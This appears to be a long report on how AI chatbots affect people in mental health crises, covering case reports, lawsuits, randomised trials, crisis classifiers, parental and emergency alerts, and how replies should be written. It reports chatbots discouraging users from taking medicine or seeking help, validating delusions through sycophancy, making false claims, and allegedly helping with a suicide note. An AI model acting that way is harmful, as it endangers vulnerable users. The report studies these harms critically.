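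A chatbot may also displace other people. It replies at once, for as long as a lonely person wants to talk, and they owe it nothing in return, so ringing a friend may begin to seem like more trouble. If they talk to friends less often, fewer people will be in a position to notice if they become ill. Romantic talk may speed this up. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so, and conversations went on more than twice as long after such messages. However, longer conversations may also lead to more romantic talk.

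A chatbot can directly discourage people from seeking help, as ChatGPT did when it advised the London man against his medicine. The effect can also be unintended, as when someone who feels a little better after each late-night conversation puts off seeing a doctor, even though the chatbot never suggested waiting.

The last route is information given at the wrong moment. A fact that is harmless to nearly everyone who asks for it may be dangerous to a person in crisis, and the chatbot may not detect the crisis. Medical information can be dangerous even to a user who is not in crisis. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors make such schedules too, but they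 know the patient's history and can adjust them if seizures return.

These routes can combine, and the person's condition affects all of them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that delusional thinking arises when a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

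Clinical case reports are best at showing the order of events. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with confusion, hallucinations and delusions of grandeur after a week without sleep. They found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, the first sent three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

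The messages came before the illness and matched what she believed, so they plausibly contributed to it. But she also had cold symptoms, a mild fever and a fast heartbeat, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes. Someone who is becoming ill may also start using a chatbot more, or ask it stranger questions, in which case the long log would be an early symptom.

The content of a delusion is weak evidence of its cause. People with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for at least a century. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* places the chatbot cases in this tradition, though it also treats a chatbot's collusion with a delusion as unsafe. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer a person's questions about the delusion. "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established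 diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the reports so far can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a more systematic search for cases in Denmark. Researchers checked the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have made their illness worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, such as for company or to learn about their symptoms.

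Neither number is a rate. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so many cases of both kinds will be missing, and staff were probably more likely to record the alarming ones. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg and thinks chatbots are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He and his colleagues say they have not shown direct causation. Caution is reasonable for patients with those illnesses, but the study cannot be used to estimate how many people chatbots have harmed.

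### The lawsuits

Families' lawsuits contain more detail than most case reports, sometimes including months of messages, but they are one side's argument. The best-known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. According to Morrin and colleagues, the conversation included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him harmful instructions, offered to help with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

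OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer that it had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk of suicide long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. Even if he was already at risk and ChatGPT often directed him to help, it could still have given him terrible replies at other times. The family has to show that those replies made the difference. California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and it generally does not count as one if the same harm would have happened anyway.

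The lawsuits against Character.AI will not resolve this question. In one of them, Megan Garcia alleged that her son Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had become deeply attached to one of its characters before he died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that what its chatbots write is protected speech, a defence that does not depend on what caused his death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and those of several other families on undisclosed terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement neither confirms nor refutes the families' accounts.

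In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, an organisation that sues technology companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI. The first concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They say he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. The other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are recovering from what they allege was psychosis brought on by months of manipulation. Their lawyers say Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died and Works wanted a reliable source of information. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

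Habib's case differs from Raine's because his family says he had no earlier illness. If they are right, that removes one rival explanation. But people who die by suicide often hide their distress, so there may have been another cause even if an investigation finds none. His conversation log could be stronger evidence if it shows his views changing step by step in response to particular replies.

Other plaintiffs were already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported in July 2026 that a Californian with bipolar disorder had sued, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that a mother sued in June over the death of her daughter, who had talked to ChatGPT on the night she died. There are so many suits that it is hard to believe ChatGPT contributed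 to harm in none of them. But their number does not show how common such harm is, because it also depends on publicity, lawyers looking for clients, and whether relatives can open the person's account.

### Surveys and trials of ordinary use

To learn what would have happened without the chatbot, researchers need to compare people who used it with similar people who did not. Surveys can follow users for a long time, but users decide how much to chat. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficient −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

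This fits displacement, but the effect is small. Multiplying the two links gives an indirect effect of about −0.02, so a large difference in chatbot use goes with a barely noticeable difference in wellbeing. A bigger problem is that the researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey, so people may have lost touch with friends before turning to Character.AI. After adjusting for earlier wellbeing and later use, the researchers found that how intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Nearly two thirds of the original group also dropped out, and they may have fared differently from those who stayed.

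Randomised trials avoid the problem of who chooses to use a chatbot by assigning people to groups at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early one, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 participants use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5). Voice users were a little less lonely than text users.

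The trial became better known for finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so this result is only a correlation, as it would be in a survey. Someone who had a bad month might have become lonelier and chatted more because of it. Loneliness also fell slightly across all participants, but the trial had no group without a chatbot to compare them with, and the researchers accept that the season or the holidays could explain the fall.

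*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and geared towards forming a bond. A warmer chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). People assigned to emotional topics finished with very slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, and researchers commonly treat 0.2 as a small effect.

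The 0.06 may not mean that emotional conversations hurt anyone. A separate group of 1,506 people used the chatbot only once, and a month later their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed emotional topics all month. People who had talked about politics had better emotional health than either group. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from benefiting from something else, but they did not randomly assign people to the one-time and month-long groups.

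Attachment changed more than health did. Over the month, 23% of participants felt increasingly sad at the end of conversations while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, about one extra person showed this pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure of 11 the number needed to harm, but the "harm" here is a pattern in people's ratings, not an illness.

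Two smaller trials included groups with no chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults either talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their social lives, but the researchers could not assign people to see it that way.

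In the other trial, 296 first-year university students spent two weeks texting another student chosen at random, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but had no greater effect on loneliness. A lack of empathy in the chatbot's messages doesn't explain this, because they expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages did. The researchers suspect that people also need to be able to care for someone else.

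Shorter experiments have more favourable results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites evidence that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness, about as well as talking to a stranger does. It also mentions that in one comparison with a human peer, the human pairs had met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. Together, the trials suggest that a few minutes of chatbot use a day has little average effect on an adult's wellbeing over a month. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots harm most of their users.

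Kirk and colleagues' trial provides hardly any evidence about rare disasters. If none of its 2,028 participants had a psychotic episode because of the chatbot, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, by the same arithmetic that limits tests before release. At 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people. Trials also use short daily sessions and monitor their participants, whereas the people in the most severe case reports had talked to a chatbot through several sleepless nights. An average effect close to zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions.

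### When lives saved and lives lost cancel out

An average can hide harm to a small group. In an invented example, a million people in crisis talk to a chatbot. For 99% of them, the conversation lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000, perhaps by calming them or persuading them to call someone. For the other 1%, it raises the risk by 1 in 1,000.

The chatbot prevents about ten deaths among the 990,000 people in the first group (990,000 ÷ 100,000 = 9.9) and causes ten among the 10,000 in the second (10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10), so the total number of deaths hardly changes. A trial comparing these million people with another million who had no chatbot would find no difference, and a company could truthfully report no average effect on mortality.

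The ten deaths the chatbot caused might leave transcripts, grieving parents and lawsuits. The ten people it saved would be alive, but neither they nor the company could prove that they would otherwise have died. Courts and newspapers therefore learn mainly about the deaths, while user surveys in which people credit a chatbot with saving them mainly reflect the lives saved.

There is a serious case that a net effect of zero would excuse the ten deaths the chatbot caused. Each life counts the same, and withdrawing the chatbot would save ten people but lead to the deaths of ten others. We accept this reasoning for some medicines, which doctors keep prescribing even though they occasionally kill a patient, because they save more people than they kill. On this view, it would be a mistake to give more weight to the ten who died merely because we know their names.

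One objection to offsetting deaths against lives saved is that the ten who died received none of the benefit, and the survival of strangers does not compensate their families. Many people also think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Saving ten patients does not excuse a surgeon who carelessly kills another. Patients taking medicines also usually receive a warning and have a doctor watching for side effects, while a person in crisis may not know that a chatbot could make things worse.

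The two views conflict less often than it seems, because a company rarely has to choose between keeping the chatbot unchanged and withdrawing it. Suppose a change would halve the added risk for the 1% but also reduce the benefit to everyone else by a tenth. The chatbot would then cause five deaths and prevent about nine. Both people who count only total deaths and people who give special weight to deaths the product causes should want that change. A net effect of zero deaths is a reason not to withdraw the chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving a fault in place when fixing it would prevent more deaths than it would add.

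The disagreement affects what the company should do when the remedy would result in more deaths than it prevents. If the company could prevent the ten deaths only by ending every conversation about suicide, and the chatbot had been preventing fifteen others, someone who counts total deaths would leave the chatbot unchanged. Someone who thinks a company must above all avoid causing deaths might still end the conversations, but would have to accept five more deaths overall.

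## Detecting a crisis in conversation and deciding whom to tell

A chatbot company has to identify users in crisis before it can treat them differently. It relies mostly on a crisis classifier, which scores how likely a user is to be in danger. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples and then choose a threshold. A score above the threshold raises a flag, and the response can range from a gentler reply to a call to the emergency services.

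### Messages, conversations and account histories

Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday that he sees no way out of his debts. On Thursday he opens a new conversation, asks for help writing a will, and then asks whether life insurance pays out after a suicide.

A classifier that reads one message at a time would assess the insurance question by itself, and a novelist, a law student or a widow could have asked that. All the companies that Saltz and Leibowicz discuss have at least a filter of this kind. It works best on explicit statements, and users can mislead it. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who told a chatbot that he was not suicidal when he was. A cheerful tone can also hide danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and happily says they are invincible and can drive around the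 clock. At the time, ChatGPT might have treated this as play.

Reading the whole conversation reveals the will, which makes the question about insurance more worrying, although people writing wills often ask about insurance anyway. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it does not give the starting rate. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of responses unsafe, or a rise from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

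Only the account's history connects the will to Monday's debts. For cases like this, OpenAI has a model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests where the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy is especially important because a mistake can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

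A chatbot has no history for people who use it without an account, and even a full history leaves gaps for people who use several chatbots or have never mentioned a past suicide attempt. Sometimes the warning comes from someone else, such as a sister who has seen the messages on a laptop. Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns raised through user reports or by third parties, and its staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is.

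### Why most alarms can be false

Of weekly ChatGPT users, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 1,500 of every million users would be in crisis. A classifier's recall is the share of users in crisis whom it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged users who are in crisis. Its false alarm rate is the share of users not in crisis whom it flags.

With 90% recall, the classifier catches 1,350 of the 1,500 users in crisis and misses 150. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. It then classifies about 99% of all users correctly, but only about 12% of the people it flags are in crisis.

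| Recall | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 150 | about 9,985 | 12% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |

OpenAI compares detecting a crisis in conversation to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, 100 would have the disease. A test as accurate as the classifier in the first row would flag 90 of them, along with about 10,000 healthy people.

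Moving from the first row to the second takes a better classifier. A company that only raises the threshold on its existing classifier will usually lose some recall, as in the third row.

False alarms also involve very different people. Someone writing a cheerful murder mystery doesn't need a helpline, but a mother writing about her son's suicide might welcome one even if she is in no danger herself. People can also use a story to talk about themselves. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* explains that the company's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide and self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts.

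Saltz and Leibowicz report that clinicians debate whether to sort people by risk at all. Some patients rated low-risk soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, while some rated high-risk are no longer in acute distress and may suffer from unnecessary treatment. A chatbot company has less information than those clinicians and far more people to assess.

### How the response determines the threshold

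Compared with the first row of the table, the third shows about 9,000 fewer people falsely flagged but 450 more people in crisis missed, or 20 false alarms avoided for each extra person missed. Reaching one more person in crisis easily justifies showing a helpline number to 20 people who don't need it, but it is much harder to justify 20 needless police visits.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the probability that a particular user is in crisis, B the good a response does if they are, and C the harm it does if they are not. The response is worth making when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C).

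If a helpline number does a thousand times as much good to someone in crisis as it does harm to someone who isn't, a company should show it whenever the probability that the user is in crisis is above about 1 in 1,000. If a police visit does only twice as much good as harm, the probability has to be above one third. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but because the ratio differs between responses, using a single threshold for all of them is a mistake. A company can use the same score to show a helpline at a low threshold and alert a relative at a much higher one.

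B in this rule is an average over everyone who really is in crisis, and a response can make things worse for some of them. A perfect classifier would remove the false alarms, but it would not help a suicidal teenager whose parent reacts to the news with violence.

### Changing the reply, the screen or the model

The least intrusive response to a suspected crisis is to change the answer. ChatGPT may leave out a dangerous detail, try to calm the user and suggest getting help. A novelist whose question is mistaken for a crisis gets a vague or oddly solemn reply. If ChatGPT misses a real crisis, it may carry on as normal and, at worst, supply information that the person could use to hurt themselves.

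A helpline card is more noticeable, but the user can still ignore it. Claude's banner offers helplines and, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, may also offer a digital safety plan. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes two levels: a "Help is available" panel for people who may need information about mental health, and a one-touch link to a crisis hotline when there are signs of suicide or self-harm. CTV News' *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide* reported that the link stays on the screen for the rest of the conversation.

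Other companies do less, or leave the decision to developers. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz found reports that xAI's Grok shared crisis resources inconsistently, and they found no mention of self-harm in the terms of use of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Meta offers a safety classifier to developers who build on its Llama models, but the developers choose whether to switch it on.

One unnecessary helpline card does almost no harm, but many of them may teach people to ignore the cards, including people who later need one. If the classifier misses someone, they may never see a helpline number they would have called. But a number alone may not be enough. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a person trained in assessing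 suicide risk.

A company can also move a sensitive conversation to a model it considers safer, as OpenAI does for some of its models. If the system raises a false alarm, the user loses the model they chose, perhaps mid-conversation, and the change of tone may feel like a rebuff. Missing a real crisis leaves the person with a model that is more likely to answer badly. The switch is easy to reverse and doesn't involve telling anyone else, so a fairly low threshold for switching makes sense.

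### Human review

When staff read a conversation, the user loses some privacy even if nothing else happens. A false alarm means a stranger reads the private messages of someone who was in no danger. If the classifier misses someone in crisis, no reviewer sees the case, so any notice that needs a reviewer's approval is never sent.

Review can remove many false alarms. Suppose reviewers check all 11,335 people flagged in the first row of the table, and approve a notice for 90% of those in crisis and 5% of the rest. They would send notices about 1,215 people in crisis and about 500 others. Precision would rise from 12% to about 71%, but no notice would go out for 135 people in crisis.

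The number of cases makes human review difficult. At 1.2 billion weekly users, the first-row classifier would flag about 13.6 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each case would take more than 28,000 full-time staff. The second-row classifier would still require nearly 6,000. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so its software must send them only a small fraction of the conversations in which someone shows signs of suicidal intent.

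OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets a target of reviewing these cases in under an hour. That is quick for human review of a difficult conversation, but it may be too slow for someone who is about to act.

### Notices to parents

OpenAI notifies parents only if they and their teenager have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), reviewers look at conversations in which the software has detected possible self-harm. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be wrong and thinks that is better than staying silent.

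Meta (2026) introduced a similar alert in July for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and planned to offer it worldwide by the end of the year. Staff check every chat the software flags, and they alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reported in October that Meta was extending its search alerts to Facebook. Meta ordinarily shows supervising parents up to ten topics from the past week but not the messages, and the teenager can see the same topics.

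As of February 2026, Anthropic allowed only adults to use Claude, so it had no teenage accounts to link to a parent's.

A false alarm can frighten a family and teach a teenager that the chatbot is not private. A missed crisis leaves parents unaware that anything is wrong. Many crises will be missed however well the classifier works, because alerts can reach only families that have set them up. If one in ten teenagers in crisis had a linked account, a classifier with 90% recall would lead to notices for at most 9% of them. The alerts may also fail in linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a test in which they were very rare, though OpenAI disputes the findings.

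A more serious objection is that the parent may be the source of the danger. A boy may be suicidal because his father beats him, or a girl because she fears what her family will do when they learn that she is gay. An alert could start the confrontation they feared, and the company would still count it as correct in its statistics. OpenAI and Meta both limit what they tell parents, which keeps the details of the conversation private, but an alert about self-harm may be enough to make a parent interrogate the child.

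One reply is that most parents want to help and are better placed to do so than anyone at a technology company. That is a good reason to have parental alerts, but not to send one in every case. Reviewers could check the conversation for signs of abuse before contacting anyone, but neither company's announcement describes such a check. Meta's policy of alerting parents when a teenager's intent is unclear makes sense if the only question is whether the teenager is at risk. If it is unclear whether the home is safe, caution could mean withholding the alert or contacting a different adult.

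### Contacts whom adults choose

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, introduced in May 2026, largely avoids this problem for adults by letting them choose whom to tell. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice, which gives the general reason for concern but none of the user's conversation with ChatGPT. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

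OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells people who receive the notice that they are not solely responsible for the user's safety and need not act as counsellors. It advises them to ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts and to call the emergency services if the danger is immediate. Research shows that asking does not make such thoughts more likely. A friend with no training may therefore have to decide whether to call the police without having read the messages that prompted the notice.

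A false alarm can embarrass the user and worry the contact, but they can usually clear it up with a phone call. The more common failure is probably that there is nobody to notify. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told the reporter or several other users about Trusted Contact. It didn't tell a colleague who opened a new account either, and when asked, it at first replied that it could not find such a feature. Trusted Contact also did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

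Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs peer support groups for people who have been suicidal, told NPR that members had asked for a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up at a chatbot's suggestion, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. The feature may therefore work best for people who already have someone they can talk to.

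### Calling the emergency services

Calling emergency services is the most intrusive response. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might report threats to other people to the police but did not refer self-harm cases, because of users' privacy. A month later it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested that alerting the authorities may be reasonable when minors express suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

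Meta has gone further, and in July 2026 was building a system to alert emergency services when an adult or teenager talking to Meta AI seemed at imminent risk of suicide. It already alerts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025.

That is about 365 a week. Each week, 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Referring all of them would mean more than 3,000 times as many calls, before counting false alarms. The emergency services could not respond to that many, so a company needs much stronger evidence than signs of intent before it calls.

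If a system misses a crisis, someone may die whom an ambulance could have reached in time. A false alarm may send police without warning to the home of someone who had written a sad poem. A police visit can also endanger someone who really is suicidal. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from mental health experts and people who had been suicidal that emergency intervention can go badly, especially for members of minority groups at higher risk of police violence.

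The best argument for calling the police is that clinicians also break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and that someone who has already begun a suicide attempt may not be able to ask for help. But clinicians usually know the patient, can ask them questions, and are accountable to a professional body. A company that calls the police about its users should accept similar obligations, including training the staff who decide and recording what happened after each call.

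### When people stop confiding

All these calculations assume that people will keep telling chatbots about their crises. Some will stop if they learn that doing so can lead the company to alert a parent or the police. Suppose a third of the 1,500 people in crisis no longer mentioned it. A classifier that still caught 90% of the others would find 900 people, only 60% of the total. The company's tests would not reveal the loss, because they would measure recall only on conversations in which people mentioned a crisis.

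*Beyond “I Can't Help with That”* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that children may withhold sensitive information when they are unsure it will stay confidential. That research does not show how many children would stop confiding in a chatbot, or whether they would tell a person instead.

The case of Sophie Rottenberg supports both sides. She was a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025 after months of describing her distress to a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. NPR saw a chat log of nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how ill she was. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she called it. With an alert, her family might have learned what she had told only the chatbot. But she may have written so openly because she thought nobody else would find out. Her mother believes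 the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people.

A sensible compromise is to tell users in advance what can lead to a notice and who will receive it, and to let adults choose. Some people will still keep quiet, but nobody will first learn of the policy when a relative calls. Giving teenagers the same choice is harder, because if they can bypass a parent, that parent may never learn of a real emergency.

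### Harm that builds up over months

A crisis classifier looks for acute danger, so it may miss harm that builds gradually over many messages, none of which need look like an emergency. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 Americans who already used general chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept a diary for four weeks. Some described getting a one-sided view of their problems, and one participant didn't notice their conversations becoming personal until one of them was upsetting.

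Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies should be accountable for design features that encourage dependence, such as constant validation, as well as for how they respond to a crisis. A study of 18 volunteers cannot show how common this kind of harm is. Several participants had few alternatives to the chatbot, including one who could not pay $200 for therapy. A warning to use the chatbot less would do little to help them unless something else took its place.

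A company could also look for gradual harm, for example by tracking how often someone talks to the chatbot through the night or mentions seeing friends. But it is hard to say when a lonely adult's chatbot use would justify telling anyone else, and most people who showed the pattern would probably not be in danger. The milder responses suit these cases better. The chatbot can suggest ringing a friend months before anyone would think of calling for help, and the suggestion does little harm if it is unnecessary.

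## How a chatbot should answer a person in distress, and how well models do it

After a system detects that someone may be in danger, the chatbot still has to reply. Relatives, reviewers and emergency services get involved in only a tiny share of these conversations, so the reply is the main safeguard for most people in distress.

### What a good answer looks like

Suppose a man who has just lost his job asks a chatbot to help him write farewell messages to everyone he knows. He may be moving abroad or planning suicide. A chatbot that just drafts the messages would miss a possible sign that he is suicidal. It should ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself. If he is emigrating, the question takes only a few seconds to answer. If he is suicidal, the chatbot should find out how immediate the danger is, give him nothing he could use to hurt himself, and keep talking with him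 while it helps him contact someone.

Clinicians have helped write more detailed standards for teenagers. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a test with 22 criteria that they refined over 11 rounds of clinical review. When a teenager hints at suicide, the chatbot should ask about intent, access to means, recent injuries and who is available to help. It should also consider that the adults at home may be unsafe.

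When a user states a delusion as fact, a chatbot should acknowledge the user's distress without affirming the belief. OpenAI has published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. In it, ChatGPT acknowledges that the user is frightened, tells them that no outside force can steal or insert thoughts, suggests slow breathing, and asks whether they would talk to a doctor or a friend.

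That distinction comes from clinical practice. An anonymous reviewer explained in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for a *Nature Medicine* study of chatbots that emotional validation is fundamental to good therapy for psychosis, but validating the belief itself can do harm. The reviewer added that such therapy is not designed to challenge beliefs as such, and works instead on whatever is driving the distress. By that standard, OpenAI's flat contradiction is debatable, because someone who is sure of a belief may stop listening. Avoiding the subject is risky too, since the person may take silence for agreement. A sensible middle course is to say once, briefly, that there is no sign the belief is true, and then return to the fear, the lost sleep and who is nearby. OpenAI's sample is also about 350 words long, with headings and lists, which is a lot to read for someone who has just written "help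 me help me".

Some users prefer the chatbot to people. OpenAI's standard separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. In its sample exchange, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is glad they enjoy it, that it is there to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The question is the best part of the reply, because suggesting that the user call a friend does little for someone who has none. The user's reason might be shyness, a bereavement or a violent home, and each calls for different advice.

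The word "glad" is harder to defend, because one of the practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to avoid giving children the impression that they care. But another warned that a cold statement that the chatbot is not the user's friend could make a young person more anxious. A good answer is therefore kind, but does not claim that the chatbot has feelings or suggest that it needs the user's company.

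### Refusing with a helpline number, or staying in the conversation

Experts disagree most about what a chatbot should do once the danger is clear. The cautious policy is to refuse to discuss suicide and give the number of a crisis line. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this policy mainly protects developers from lawsuits and bad publicity. A teenager disclosing suicidal thoughts for the first time may feel brushed off and not try again. An adult who has already had a bad experience with a helpline gains nothing from being given its number.

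Their alternative is based on programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other laypeople to notice a crisis, calm the person and connect them with help. Such a chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking before and during any referral, and look for a next step the person is willing to take, such as joining a peer-support group, getting help with housing, or rehearsing a call to a crisis line. It would also make clear that trained people are more reliable, and would recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. The proposal covers only adults and older adolescents.

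Kaveladze and colleagues make their argument without a trial comparing the two approaches. They cite a survey of Americans who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis, most of whom wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. The survey left out people who avoid chatbots in a crisis. Seven of the fourteen authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the writing, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. They disclose these ties. They also suggest that governments shield developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines, which could benefit Microsoft. That is a good reason to check the argument against other evidence, but not to dismiss it.

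The interviews by Cha and colleagues provide some, although five of those six authors also had Microsoft affiliations and one co-wrote both papers. The researchers showed 19 American social workers, therapists and other practitioners pairs of chatbot replies to invented messages from young people. The practitioners criticised refusals as dismissive, and one said a refusal could teach a child who already felt alone never to reach out again. But most were also alarmed by replies that missed a hint and supplied dangerous information. They generally wanted chatbots to lead young people to human help. One thought none of these conversations should be happening in ChatGPT.

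The practitioners also described how a referral can fail. A girl who does not realise that her relationship with an adult is abusive is unlikely to call a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name. Telling a child that school staff must report abuse is accurate, but it may scare the child into silence. The practitioners sometimes disagreed. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one thought the advice could be very dangerous in that situation and another endorsed it.

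An advantage of refusing is that it cannot reveal a dangerous fact or endorse a plan. Every further reply is another chance to make a mistake. If each reply had a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, a conversation of 30 replies would have a 26% chance of including at least one serious mistake. Continuing the conversation is therefore safer only if the model does it well, and a company with a weak model may do less harm by referring people elsewhere.

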